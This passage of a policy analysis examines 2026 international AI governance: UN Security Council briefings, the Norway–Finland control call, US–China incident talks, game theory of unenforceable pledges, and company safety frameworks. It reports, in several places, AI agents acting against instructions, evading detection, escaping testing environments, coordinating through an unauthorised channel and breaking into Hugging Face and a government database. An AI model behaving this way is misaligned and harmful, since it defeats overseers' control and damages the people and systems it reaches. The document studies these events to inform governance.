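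The Council had discussed AI more generally before. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. The British meeting came four months before the Bletchley summit, so the summit can't have first brought AI to the Council. The British government organised both and was already worried about AI.

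Four outsiders briefed the Council in 2026. Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told members that leading companies' AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and international agreements to promote safe designs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest account of these proposals.

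The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. He also wanted stronger rules on disclosing incidents, but warned against "fear-based narratives" and thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. All four speakers run or advise organisations with a stake in the outcome. Delangue's remedy is more open-source AI, which is Hugging Face's business, and large developers can afford testing standards that would burden a smaller rival. Having a stake does not make any of them wrong. However, the Council did not hear from anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

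Governments agreed that the subject was important but agreed on little else. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom and called for international regulation. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He also promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

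Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted development and security to be given equal weight, and warned against blocs that force other countries to take sides. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but thought each state should choose its own controls, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and responses to security risks").

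This is good evidence for the modest version of the defenders' claim, since foreign ministers now openly discuss loss of control of an AI system in the Security Council. But it is poor evidence that a rule is emerging, because the United States and Russia, which can both veto a resolution, rejected the idea of shared international controls.

In New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance outright. In September Trump also rejected it, but added that the United States would watch the technology closely and stay ahead in it "safely and responsibly". The addition suggests that he felt some expectation to address safety. But it committed him to nothing, and the United States had agreed to far more at Bletchley under Joe Biden, so any socialisation that took place there did not survive the change of administration.

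### The Norway–Finland call

Two days before the Council met, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its demands go well beyond any summit declaration. Støre and Stubb want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

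The call includes thresholds, testing and human control, which had all disappeared from the summit texts after Seoul. It is still only an appeal, in which the signatories promise no date or money and agree only to "explore" the new institution. Most of them could make testing mandatory in their own countries without waiting for others, so the call will be easier to judge once it is clear which of them do.

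The call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish version of the announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 20 November, Gill cited 32 states and the Commission.

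The 32 states behind the call are about 17 per cent of the UN's members. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively expect a norm to tip at a third, which would be about 64 states, so the call is halfway there. It has slightly more backers than the much less demanding Bletchley text, which 28 countries signed, and slightly fewer than a rival statement in favour of AI-led growth. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed that joint statement in June 2026 at a Washington meeting on supply chains.

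Which countries have signed matters more than how many. The United States and China, the two critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, were not among the first signatories. Canada, Germany and Singapore were, as were Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa, so support is not limited to rich Western countries. But nearly all of these signatories will be buying or regulating frontier models built by others, much like the countries that supported a ban on land mines without ever having made any.

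### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It was separate from the Bletchley series and much smaller than New Delhi, with about 150 participants expected in person or online. The organisers left military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated text. The proposal under discussion was a common framework for managing AI risk. Gill said countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, but that it was "not a treaty, it's not regulation".

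The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed the meeting by asking governments to start talks on that framework. It would cover shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

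Some of the pressures that weakened the Paris and New Delhi texts were also present in Bridgetown. The summit there issued a "Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity". In Xinhua's account, the document's main request was for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

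The request for investment is also relevant to safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. If an AI agent breaks into a bank in a country with no such team, the lack of capacity is itself a safety problem. Mottley made a similar argument about small states, which she thinks should be able to buy a frontier model only if they can also switch it off. The summit in New Delhi made no such connection between development and severe risk.

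Guterres also said that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That figure seems too high, because 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, which leaves only about 103 others. But even if the true figure is much lower, the summit series had missed a large part of the world, and the UN meetings had begun to reach it.

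### What else could have caused the attention

The most obvious alternative to the summits as an explanation is the release of ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people tried a chatbot, and their leaders would have begun to talk about AI even without the Bletchley summit. ChatGPT is probably the main reason that summit took place. But it explains the general rise in talk about AI better than it explains why presidents were discussing loss of control in the autumn of 2026, nearly four years after its release.

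Faster progress is a better explanation of that. In its first report, the UN's scientific panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Company heads had also become blunter. Amodei told the Security Council that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports these warnings alongside the prospect of systems that could soon improve themselves. Ministers could read about both the progress and the warnings in a newspaper without attending a summit.

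Incidents involving OpenAI's agents were another cause. In July 2026 a swarm of them broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the attack just as the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

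The timing fits this explanation well. In mid-June, a few weeks before the attack, the G7 leaders met in Évian with the heads of several AI companies. Tanner and colleagues report that, apart from children's safety, the AI discussions there centred on supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure. By late September, several of the same governments were calling for control of frontier models. No meeting in the summit series took place between those dates.

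The participants' own statements support the same conclusion. In the Norway–Finland call, the signatories justify acting now by citing AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and then warnings from scientists and executives. They welcome "recently launched initiatives" without naming any and do not mention Bletchley or Seoul. Delangue appeared before the Security Council partly because agents had attacked his company. When Gill spoke of "momentum" before Bridgetown, the examples were the Norway–Finland call and a newer call from a meeting Macron had hosted.

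Politicians' silence about earlier summits is weak evidence that the summits had no influence. Politicians justify a new appeal by citing this summer's emergency, and few would think to credit a 2023 communiqué even if it had shaped their officials' thinking.

The incidents also can't explain every government's alarm, because Britain was already alarmed a year earlier. Its September 2025 statement to the Security Council, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, said that "superintelligence is on the horizon" and warned of new chemical and biological weapons within reach of malign actors. France is a better example of a government whose tone changed. At the same meeting, its delegate hailed AI as "the major technological revolution of our century" and stressed its use for peace and the common good, according to the United Nations record. Twelve months later, Barrot compared it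 with the beginnings of the atom bomb and with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Whether attending a summit made a difference

If the summits caused governments to take up frontier risk, the countries that went to Bletchley should have been more ready than similar countries to act on it later. The Norway–Finland call, which 20 countries signed at its launch, allows a rough test. Ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley were among those first signatories (about 36 per cent), compared with ten of the 165 other UN members (about 6 per cent).

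The large apparent effect rests on an unfair comparison. Britain invited countries with AI industries, money or regional influence, which were already more likely to take an interest. The Nordic countries allow a fairer comparison because they are roughly similar in wealth and interest in technology. None of the five attended Bletchley in its own right, although Finland, Denmark and Sweden belong to the EU, which did. Four signed the call at its launch, and two of them wrote it.

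Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the four summits and presumably absorbed more of the discussion than anyone else, but none of them was among the first signatories of the most demanding statement on frontier risk that governments have produced. Britain and France had initiatives of their own by then, so their absence does not suggest indifference. Still, hosting a summit seems neither necessary nor sufficient for joining the statement.

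Evidence from 20 countries and one document cannot settle whether the summits caused governments to discuss frontier risk. It is still more informative than the speech counts, because it compares governments with different exposure to the summits.

### Attention rose as the summit texts softened

Governments discussed frontier risk most after the summits had stopped mentioning it, which is strange if the summits were driving the discussion. Timing may partly explain this, since governments agreed the New Delhi text in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Interest in frontier risk may well have fallen in 2025 and early 2026, at the summits and elsewhere, and then recovered abruptly. Nobody can rule this out without yearly figures on what leaders said about severe harm.

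Governments that cared about frontier risk also had good reason to address it outside the summits. At a summit they needed the agreement of a host with other priorities and of dozens of guests, including a US administration hostile to international rules. Støre and Stubb needed only the leaders who already agreed with them, and could leave the text open for others to join, so their text was stronger but had fewer signatories. France took part in both kinds of effort. Its 2025 summit statement barely touched on frontier models, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a later and smaller effort, describes their risks as "inherently global".

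A third possibility is that the summits did have an effect, but slowly and indirectly. The best evidence comes from experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July 2026. They saw governments' views of AI risk converging across different forums, and gave part of the credit to two scientific reports, the UN panel's and the international report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. These were anonymous impressions from one discussion, and the convergence they described also covered jobs and deepfakes. But they do point to a specific way a summit could have influenced governments' later views, through the report commissioned there.

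The contents of the Norway–Finland call also offer some support. Testing before deployment, independent evaluation and capability thresholds were all under discussion in 2023 and 2024. The leaders of 20 countries agreed on them about two months after the Hugging Face attack, which is very fast for diplomacy and suggests that their officials were building on earlier work. But researchers and companies were already writing about these ideas before the first summit, at Bletchley, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023.

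On this evidence, the summits were probably a minor cause of the attention frontier risk received in 2026, and the agents' behaviour a major one. The summits are more likely to have influenced what governments asked for once they were alarmed. Confirming this would require finding out whether the drafters of the Norway–Finland call had worked on the Seoul text or taken wording from it.

The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be another test. If its declaration brings back loss of control and thresholds after a year in which governments discussed both at the UN, the most likely explanation would be that summit declarations reflect governments' concerns more than they create them.

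## When unenforceable talk changes what rivals do

The argument about norms requires governments and companies to start caring about something they did not care about before. But talk at a summit can sometimes change what rivals do even if their aims stay the same and no court or regulator will punish a broken promise. Game theorists have a fairly exact account of when this can happen, and it depends largely on how much each side would gain by racing ahead alone.

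### Two developers and a promise

Suppose each of two frontier AI developers must choose whether to finish its safety tests before releasing its next model (restrain) or to release the model as soon as it can (race). The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
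| The developer races | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does best if both restrain. A developer that races alone gains a commercial lead but also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so its payoff is only 3. A developer that restrains while its rival races loses the market and gets 0.

Let p be the probability one developer assigns to the other showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better if 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A developer that thinks the odds are even expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a conversation raises its estimate to 0.7 without changing its aims, the technology or the law, it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it shows restraint.

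If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the industry for good, then racing is worth 2 + 3p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will show restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by doing the same, so reassurance will not stop it from racing. Economists call this version a prisoner's dilemma. The version with a 3 is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone.

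Fear of being left behind has a different effect from hope of winning. If restraining alone were a disaster, worth −6 in the table instead of 0, the developer would need to be 8/9 sure that its rival will restrain before doing so itself. A good enough assurance could supply that confidence. So it is worth talking to a frightened rival, even one whose fear is intense, but not to a rival that would race against a partner it fully trusted, at least if the talks cover only intentions.

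### Aumann's objection

The example assumes that the conversation raises confidence. Robert Aumann, a game theorist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, doubted that it should. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), he pointed out that a player who does not intend to cooperate may still want the other to. In the table, a developer that is going to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it has reason to promise restraint. A developer that means to restrain will make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it.

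Suppose that half of all developers in this position intend to show restraint, and that all of these promise to. If every would-be racer makes the same promise, a rival who hears it should still put the chance of restraint at 0.5. The rival's confidence should rise above 2/3 only if fewer than half of the would-be racers are willing to lie, and it should reach 0.7 if about 43 per cent are.

Would-be racers might hold back from lying because employees can leak the real plan, legislators can quote the promise back, and a rival that has been fooled once will discount the next assurance. Each of these is a penalty for lying, so the promise is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense. The penalty depends on somebody being able to tell that the developer broke its word, which is one more reason to make the promise precise.

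Another reply holds even if lying has no downside. In Aumann's argument, the developer has already decided to race when it speaks. A developer that speaks before deciding may promise restraint, expect its rival to believe it, and then find that restraint is its best choice. Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* by having some participants send their message before they chose and others after. Messages improved cooperation much more when they came first. But Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile in games where each player had a stake in what the other chose, as Aumann's argument predicts.

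So the objection is a reason to expect less from promises between rivals, but not to dismiss them as worthless. It also suggests that talks about restraint should do more good before a company has paid for its data centre and announced a release date.

### Agreeing whom to call

Unenforceable talk works best in pure coordination problems, where nobody has a reason to lie. Suppose two governments want to be able to reach each other after an AI incident. They could go through their foreign ministries or their cybersecurity agencies, and neither government minds which, so long as both choose the same one. If each guesses at random, they will match half the time. One message is enough to settle the choice, and both sides will act on it without enforcement because neither gains by misleading the other.

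Talk also works well when cooperation is risky but nobody profits from deceit. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had pairs choose between a safe option that paid the same whatever the partner did and one that paid more, but only if both chose it. Without messages, players almost always chose the safe option. When both could announce their intentions first, they nearly always chose the higher-paying one.

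A government may not report an AI incident even if it knows whom to call. Reporting one means admitting that one of its companies lost control of a model, and may reveal what the model can do. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government could have contacted Sweden, but it said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Setting up an incident channel is therefore easier than getting an embarrassed government to use it.

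### What happens in the laboratory

Talk has increased cooperation more in experiments than the theory predicts. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) pooled the results of more than 100 experimental treatments from 1958 to 1992. In a social dilemma, each person gains by being selfish and the group loses, as in the version of the game with a 5. Letting people talk face to face beforehand raised the cooperation rate by more than 45 percentage points in games played once and by about 40 points in repeated games.

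*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 comparisons and also found that communication had a large effect on cooperation. The effect was about one standard deviation, so the average participant who could communicate was more cooperative than roughly 84 per cent of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21 standard deviations, against 0.46 for written messages. Communication also helped larger groups more than smaller ones, which is mildly encouraging for summits.

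Players who cared only about money would have ignored these conversations. Most likely, many people also dislike breaking a promise to someone they have just met. The content of the talk matters too. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, Communication, and Assumptions about Other People's Behavior in a Commons Dilemma Situation*, found that groups who discussed an unrelated topic cooperated hardly more than groups who did not talk.

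The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg built experiments that look much more like diplomacy. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), they put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each, and every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a nonbinding target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of how much they would contribute.

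Most groups that knew the threshold was 150 reached it. Other groups knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. They could also make proposals and pledges, but nearly all of them contributed too little. They pledged less than their proposals required and then gave less than they had pledged.

The difference comes from what one more chip is worth. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, a student can spend €1 and save €15. With an unknown threshold, a €1 chip in the uncertain range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it, plus the 5-cent return. The ten students together gain €2 from the chip, but the one who buys it loses money on average. Talk could therefore solve the problem when the threshold was known, but mostly couldn't when it was uncertain.

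Frontier AI resembles the harder version, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people lose control of it. This makes the ministers' plan in Seoul to identify risk thresholds look more valuable than its weak wording suggested. If developers agreed on where the danger begins, each would gain less by racing past that point alone. To establish where it begins, governments would need evidence that their rivals also believe, and declaring a number wouldn't provide it.

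*An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the method of the Paris climate agreement. Players again set a target and made individual pledges, and in some groups they then reviewed one another's efforts. Players who expected a review set higher targets and pledged more, but the review had little effect on how much they gave. If AI summits review old promises, as the Helsinki meetings did, the reviews may improve the promises more than the conduct, unless someone outside the summits is ready to use the findings.

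### Students and states

Laboratory students differ from governments in ways that mostly make the experiments too optimistic. A student risks a few euros, decides alone and meets the other players for an hour, while a president answers to voters or a party, relies on advisers whose job is to suspect the other side, and may leave office before the promise falls due. Students also control the chips they play with. Trump could promise Xi that American developers would hold back, but companies build the models, and his June 2026 executive order on advanced AI disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues.

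Experienced negotiators care about fairness too, though. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. The leaders played a game in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They were more likely than students to give up the money rather than accept a low offer. This concern for fairness may lead elites to keep a balanced bargain and to break one that they find insulting.

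Repetition is the main advantage that states have. If rivals play the game with a 5 repeatedly, and each permanently abandons restraint once the other cheats, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and then loses 2 in every later one. Restraint is the better choice as long as each side gives the next round at least a third of the weight it gives the current one. But each must be able to detect the other's cheating, and both must expect later rounds. A government won't expect them if it thinks the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently.

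### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on the Sunday before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides did not discuss export controls on AI chips there. The AI talks were part of wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

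At the end of the visit, the two governments each announced that they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by or in November, and that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

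Neither announcement limited what anyone may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and the Center on International Cooperation called the outcome a "narrow" deal on incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline, red lines for nuclear systems, and human control over serious cyberattacks among experts' proposals. Of these three, the September announcements included only the hotline.

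The governments did not even agree on a name for the technology. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement called it AI throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but a name is about the easiest thing for two governments to agree on.

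American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, but no second round followed. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the November session the "next round", so the Chinese side apparently counted September's discussions as an earlier round.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the Chinese government's public summary had not listed testing as a subject. It also found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

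Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but not what they would be. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation; AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest version of his remarks. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons two years earlier, so this extended an existing understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

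| Subject | What the governments announced | What was still open in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Another exchange by or in November | Whether a separate session took place |
| Incident channel | An agreement to set one up | Its staff, its threshold for an alert and its opening date |
| Military decisions | Human involvement in major operations, by Bessent's account | How either side could check |
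| Pace of AI development | Nothing | Any limit at all |

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. The Shenzhen meeting may have served as the November exchange, since Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which game Washington and Beijing are playing

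A two-player game is a more reasonable simplification here than in most of world politics. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But this imbalance means the two sides' payoffs probably differ, because a leader and a follower give up different things when they slow down.

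American officials have described the race mostly in terms of fear. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken at face value, these remarks imply that restraining alone would be terrible for the United States. Washington would therefore need more confidence that China would also restrain itself, but there is still some room for reassurance. Trump's remark that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins", is closer to the version with a 5, as is his reluctance to add guardrails in case the United States loses its lead.

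Public remarks are weak evidence of payoffs because politicians also use them to bargain and please voters. Conduct is somewhat better evidence. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said competition had "nothing to do with" the understanding on military decisions. He was probably right, and the separation makes cooperation easier, but it also confirms that the talks did not cover the race itself. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

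Companies have recently shown more restraint than governments. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's development, ABC News reported. This suggests that at least some developers do not see racing as the best response to everything their rivals might do. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, so his restraint seems to depend partly on what others do, as it would in a stag hunt. Neither announcement came from a summit, and a public promise to slow down is open to Aumann's objection until outsiders can check it.

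### The hotline of 1963

Advocates of an AI channel often cite the direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his urgent cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was announcing his decisions on Moscow radio because it was faster.

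On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up the line. It was a formal agreement, with a technical annex that specified the cable route, the radio backup, the teleprinters and the encryption. Each side would write in its own language, and there was no telephone because speech can be misheard. The memorandum did not oblige either side to send messages or build fewer missiles.

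The line opened on 30 August 1963, 71 days after the signing. The same interval, counted from the end of Xi's visit to Washington, ends on 5 December 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the diplomats of 1963 had settled the technical details before they signed, while the September announcement left much of that work undone.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers launched aircraft towards the scene while Soviet ships were nearby. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

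The message gave Kosygin an innocent explanation when he needed one, and Soviet crews could check it by watching where the planes went. A false claim would have been exposed within minutes, which weakens the objection Aumann might raise, that an attacker would have sent the same message. Nobody can prove that Kosygin would have reacted badly without it, and the two countries could also have communicated through their embassies. Still, this is a plausible case of unenforceable talk making a dangerous mistake less likely.

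The hotline was less useful when a government had something to hide, because it couldn't ensure that messages were true. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Carter publicly called the answer false.

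It did nothing visible to slow the arms race. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The American stockpile, already near its peak in 1963, passed 31,000 in 1967. Treaties later set limits that each side could check with satellites and eventually with inspectors.

### What an AI channel could do by itself

The case for a channel between governments that agree to no restraint rests on a danger that did not exist in 1963. A swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could break into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or the start of an attack. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Both governments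 would lose if an accident led to a conflict that neither wanted, however fiercely they were competing.

Aumann's objection applies here too, because an American intelligence agency that Beijing had caught inside the power company would also blame a runaway agent. An explanation given after the victim complains therefore deserves little trust. A warning given before the victim notices anything is much more believable, because a real attacker would not want to reveal the operation. The channel will therefore be most useful if each side reports early and includes something the other can check, such as the addresses the agents used or a way to shut them out.

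A government can't use a hotline to give other governments early warning of an incident that only the company involved knows about. The OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics in June 2026, about three months before the prime minister disclosed it.

The argument that a channel leaves the race untouched is also correct, as far as it goes. Trump and Xi made no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes of the dialogue as a whole. A government that receives an incident alert learns that something has already gone wrong, but it learns very little about whether its rival will show restraint next year, so there is no obvious reason for p in the table to rise.

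The planned exchange on testing could do slightly more. If a country that restrained alone found out early enough to catch up with its rival, its payoff might be 1 instead of 0, and it would need only even odds that the rival would also restrain to choose restraint itself. Each side would have to learn what the other is training and how far along it is, which neither has offered to reveal. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes. This is realistic, but such information is unlikely to show who is racing.

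A channel can also become more useful after it opens. In 1971, eight years after the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses as a possible model for AI. These centres handle routine notifications around the clock, so their staff can learn before a crisis whether the other side answers. That matters with China, whose defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

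Washington and Beijing have no equivalent of the sentence from 1971. An AI version might require an alert whenever a developer finds that its agents have entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Both governments could agree to that without slowing any training runs, and each would find out fairly soon whether the other was complying.

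## Whether summit pledges are kept

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul did fairly well on the promise that is easiest to check, which was to publish a safety framework. Of the 20 signatories, 12 had done so by March 2025, a month after the deadline. It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks, and there is little evidence that signing made any model safer.

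### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The the words "as appropriate" let each company decide how carefully to test a model that no customer has used yet. This concession looked small in 2024 but has looked larger since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

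Each company also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, to explain how it chose them, and to give examples. No outside body sets a minimum, so two companies could both keep this promise with very different thresholds. One might withhold any model that gives a biology student useful help with a pathogen, while another might withhold only a model that could guide a complete novice through every step.

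The companies promised to set all this out in a safety framework before the Paris summit, and none of their other main promises had a deadline.

In the most demanding clause, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. Tech Monitor reported this as a pledge to terminate research on such products. Bengio particularly welcomed the clause but thought formal regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The wording gives good grounds for his caution, because each company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so it would rarely have to admit that the clause applied.

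### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of these documents. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The 12 that had published were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

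Inflection's silence makes little difference to frontier risk, because it had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. Mistral's matters more, because it is Europe's best-known developer of large models. 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu were the only Chinese signatories, so no Chinese company had kept the promise. If the Seoul pledge was meant to set a norm for both American and Chinese developers, it had so far failed on the Chinese side.

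Counting Elon Musk's xAI among the 12 is also slightly generous. On the day the Paris summit opened, the company published a draft, which it said would apply to future models that it was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

The count from early 2025 is a better test of the pledge than a count made today would be, because the EU and California now legally require the largest developers to have such frameworks. A developer that first published one in 2026 may have done so only to comply with the law, not because of the Seoul pledge.

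### How good the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues of the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice from all its competitors would have scored 52 per cent.

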